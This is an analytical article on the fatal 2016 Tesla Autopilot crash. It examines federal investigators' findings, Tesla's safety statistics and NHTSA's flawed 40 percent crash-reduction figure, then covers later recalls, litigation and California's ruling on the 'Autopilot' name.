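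The NTSB supported his claim that people who overestimate the system pay less attention, but it inferred what Brown believed from how he behaved. It concluded that the way Brown used Autopilot indicated "a lack of understanding of system limitations". Yet it also said that it could not determine why he was inattentive, and that he either did not know the manual's guidance or did not heed it. Perhaps the board meant that Brown was clearly relying on the automation, but that it couldn't tell what he was doing instead of driving. A driver who understood the limits but had stopped paying attention after many uneventful miles, as Norman would predict, might have left the same data. The NTSB also cited research that supports Norman's view, writing that people are "poor at monitoring automation".

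Niedermeyer's claim about publicity got the least support. NHTSA treated the name "Autopilot" as outside the scope of its investigation. One NTSB member, Christopher Hart, criticized the name in a separate statement, which Sumwalt joined. Hart wrote that airline pilots know they still have a crucial role when the autopilot is on, but that the public may conclude from the name that they need not pay attention. This is close to Niedermeyer's view, but Hart offered no evidence that Brown or anyone else had reasoned this way.

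The NTSB's recommendations did not cover marketing either. The agency asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to confine their systems to suitable conditions and find better ways to sense whether the driver is engaged. These measures are closer to Templeton's remedies than to Niedermeyer's. Musk said the changes in version 8.0 would probably have prevented Brown's death. This is plausible, because under the new rules three warnings in one trip could shut Autopilot off, and Brown had let six continue until the chime sounded. If Musk was right, Tesla could have saved Brown by changing its software, without any change to its publicity.

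The day before the NTSB's hearing, Brown's family released a statement through a law firm. "We heard numerous times that the car killed our son," they wrote. "That is simply not the case." They said there had been "a small window of time" in which neither Brown nor the car noticed the truck, though seven seconds is not a short time at the wheel. They also said that tolerating no deaths would stop innovation. Reuters' *Family of Tesla Driver Killed in Autopilot Crash Does Not Blame Car* (2017) added that Tesla and the family's lawyer would not say whether they had reached a settlement. The statement is a fair reply to anyone who claimed that the car malfunctioned and killed him, but it does little to answer Niedermeyer, whose complaint was about what Tesla led drivers to expect.

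### One death in 130 million miles

Tesla defended Autopilot mainly with statistics. In its statement of 30 June 2016, it said that Brown's was the first known death in just over 130 million miles driven with Autopilot on, compared with one death per 94 million miles among all vehicles in the United States. It called the data "unequivocal" and said that Autopilot, used with driver oversight, produced a "statistically significant improvement in safety".

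One death is too few to support this claim. CleanTechnica's article, which was friendly to Tesla, quoted a reader making the same objection on the day of the announcement. The calculation below is original to this reference.

Suppose that fatal crashes happen independently and at a constant rate per mile. The number of deaths in 130 million miles then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, with some unknown average *m*. A 95% interval for *m* leaves out values that would make the observed count of one too surprising in either direction:

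- At the high end, the chance of seeing one death or none is 2.5%. This means e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.025, so *m* is about 5.57.
- At the low end, the chance of seeing at least one death is 2.5%. This means 1 − e^(−m) = 0.025, so *m* is about 0.0253.

Dividing 130 million miles by each value gives a range from about one death per 23 million miles to one per 5 billion. The data could not rule out that Autopilot was four times as deadly as the national average, or that it was more than fifty times safer. If its true rate had been exactly the national average, there would still have been about a 60% chance of seeing no more than one death in that distance. A second death the next day, or counting the disputed crash in China, would have cut Tesla's figure to one death per 65 million miles, well below the national average in miles per death.

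More data would solve that problem, but the comparison would still be unfair. The national figure covers vehicles of every age, including motorcycles, on every kind of road. Tesla's figure covers fairly new, well-protected cars, whose drivers were supposed to use Autosteer on highways, where deaths per mile are generally lower. Every crash that an attentive driver prevented also improves Autopilot's record. A better test would compare similar Teslas on similar roads with Autopilot on and off. Tesla had no basis for calling the evidence unequivocal, though none of this shows that Autopilot was dangerous. *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety*, a later defense by Tesla, put Autopilot at about ten times safer than the US average. Tesla had billions of miles of data by then, but a comparison with the national average still mixes different cars and roads.

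### The 40 percent figure

In its closing report, NHTSA wrote that the cars' crash rate "dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation", which seemed to give Tesla stronger evidence of Autopilot's safety. When the NTSB criticized Autopilot that September, Tesla answered that the system "significantly increases safety" and cited the government's study.

NHTSA had counted crashes in which an airbag deployed and divided them by the miles driven before and after each car got Autosteer. According to a footnote, these were all the cars' miles, with Autopilot on or off. So even a sound result would have given the crash rate of cars with Autosteer installed, whether or not their drivers were using it.

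The agency's result was not sound. Quality Control Systems Corp., a data-analysis company in Maryland, sued for the underlying data under the Freedom of Information Act and received it in November 2018. The company's paper *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) reproduced the agency's totals of 86 airbag crashes in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer and 192 in 235.9 million afterwards. Those are rates of about 1.33 and 0.81 crashes per million miles, a drop of 39%.

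The problem was missing mileage. For 14,260 cars, almost a third of the total, Tesla had supplied a reading from some time after Autosteer was installed but none from before. For the period before Autosteer, NHTSA counted 15 airbag crashes in these cars but no miles. Another 8,881 cars had a gap between the last reading before installation and the first one after it. NHTSA left out the miles driven in that gap, which were 2.6 times the "before" miles it counted for those cars. Leaving out miles while keeping the crashes inflates a crash rate, and these omissions inflated the "before" rate more than the "after" rate.

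Only 5,714 cars, 13% of the total, had complete records. In that group, the rate of airbag crashes rose 59% after Autosteer, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. The company did not conclude that Autosteer made the cars 59% more dangerous. It said it could not vouch for the data, and its own statistical model gave the odd result that cars with more miles were less likely to have had an airbag crash. The sample may also leave out cars scrapped before they could get Autosteer, which would make the "before" period look safer than it was. The company also cited insurance research that found 13% fewer collision claims with Autopilot enabled, but no significant effect on injury or property-damage claims. The analysis shows that NHTSA's 40% figure was unreliable, but not whether Autosteer made crashes more or less common.

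NHTSA was already calling its own assessment "cursory" by May 2018. After the analysis came out, it told Autocar it was reviewing the report "with interest".

Niedermeyer (2019) discussed the analysis in *NHTSA's Flawed Autopilot Safety Study Unmasked*, published in The Drive on 11 February, three days after the analysis was released. He had doubted the 40% figure since early 2017, because NHTSA did not seem to have separated Autosteer's effect from that of automatic emergency braking and collision warnings. This was a good objection, since Tesla had introduced those features before Autosteer, and some of the "before" miles therefore came from cars that did not yet have them.

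Niedermeyer explained the missing mileage clearly and admitted that the sample of complete records was too small to be definitive. He was less careful about motives, writing that NHTSA might have been incompetent or "colluded with Tesla". He gave no evidence of collusion, though the agency deserves criticism for having fought to keep the data secret. He also relied on the NTSB's findings about driver monitoring and road restrictions, which were a stronger basis for criticizing Autopilot than the disputed crash rates.

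### Later evidence

The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2017 that some of Tesla's engineers had thought Autopilot was not ready, and that one had said so in a resignation letter shortly before the October 2015 release. This is the only later evidence specifically about the launch of the first Autopilot. It suggests that Tesla had heard serious doubts from inside the company as well as from critics, although the engineers' objections don't prove that Tesla was wrong to go ahead.

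Autopilot 2.0 had more cameras than the first release and used Tesla's own vision software instead of Mobileye's. Some later models also had a camera facing the driver. Crossing trucks remained a problem, though. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* covers a March 2019 crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in which a 2018 Model 3 hit a truck crossing a highway.

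In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States, both old and new, after NHTSA concluded that Autosteer's safeguards might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla issued an over-the-air update with more prominent warnings and additional checks on the driver. NHTSA's position was now much closer to what the NTSB had said in 2017.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla partly responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo. A Model S on Autopilot had killed a young woman standing beside a parked vehicle and badly injured her companion. Tesla's share of the damages was about $243 million, most of it punitive. The driver had been reaching for his phone with his foot on the accelerator, and he testified that he had trusted the technology too much. His testimony is more direct evidence of overreliance than anything from Brown's crash, because he survived to describe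 what he had believed, though he also had a reason to shift some of the blame. Tesla had already said it would appeal the verdict when the trial judge refused to overturn it in February 2026.

In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted an administrative judge's ruling that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" in its marketing was misleading. The department gave Tesla time to change its marketing or face a suspension of its license to sell cars. In February 2026, it announced that Tesla had stopped using the term in its California marketing and would keep its license. The case was about advertising from years after Brown's death, but the ruling gave official backing to Niedermeyer's criticism of the name, which the federal investigations had mostly not addressed.
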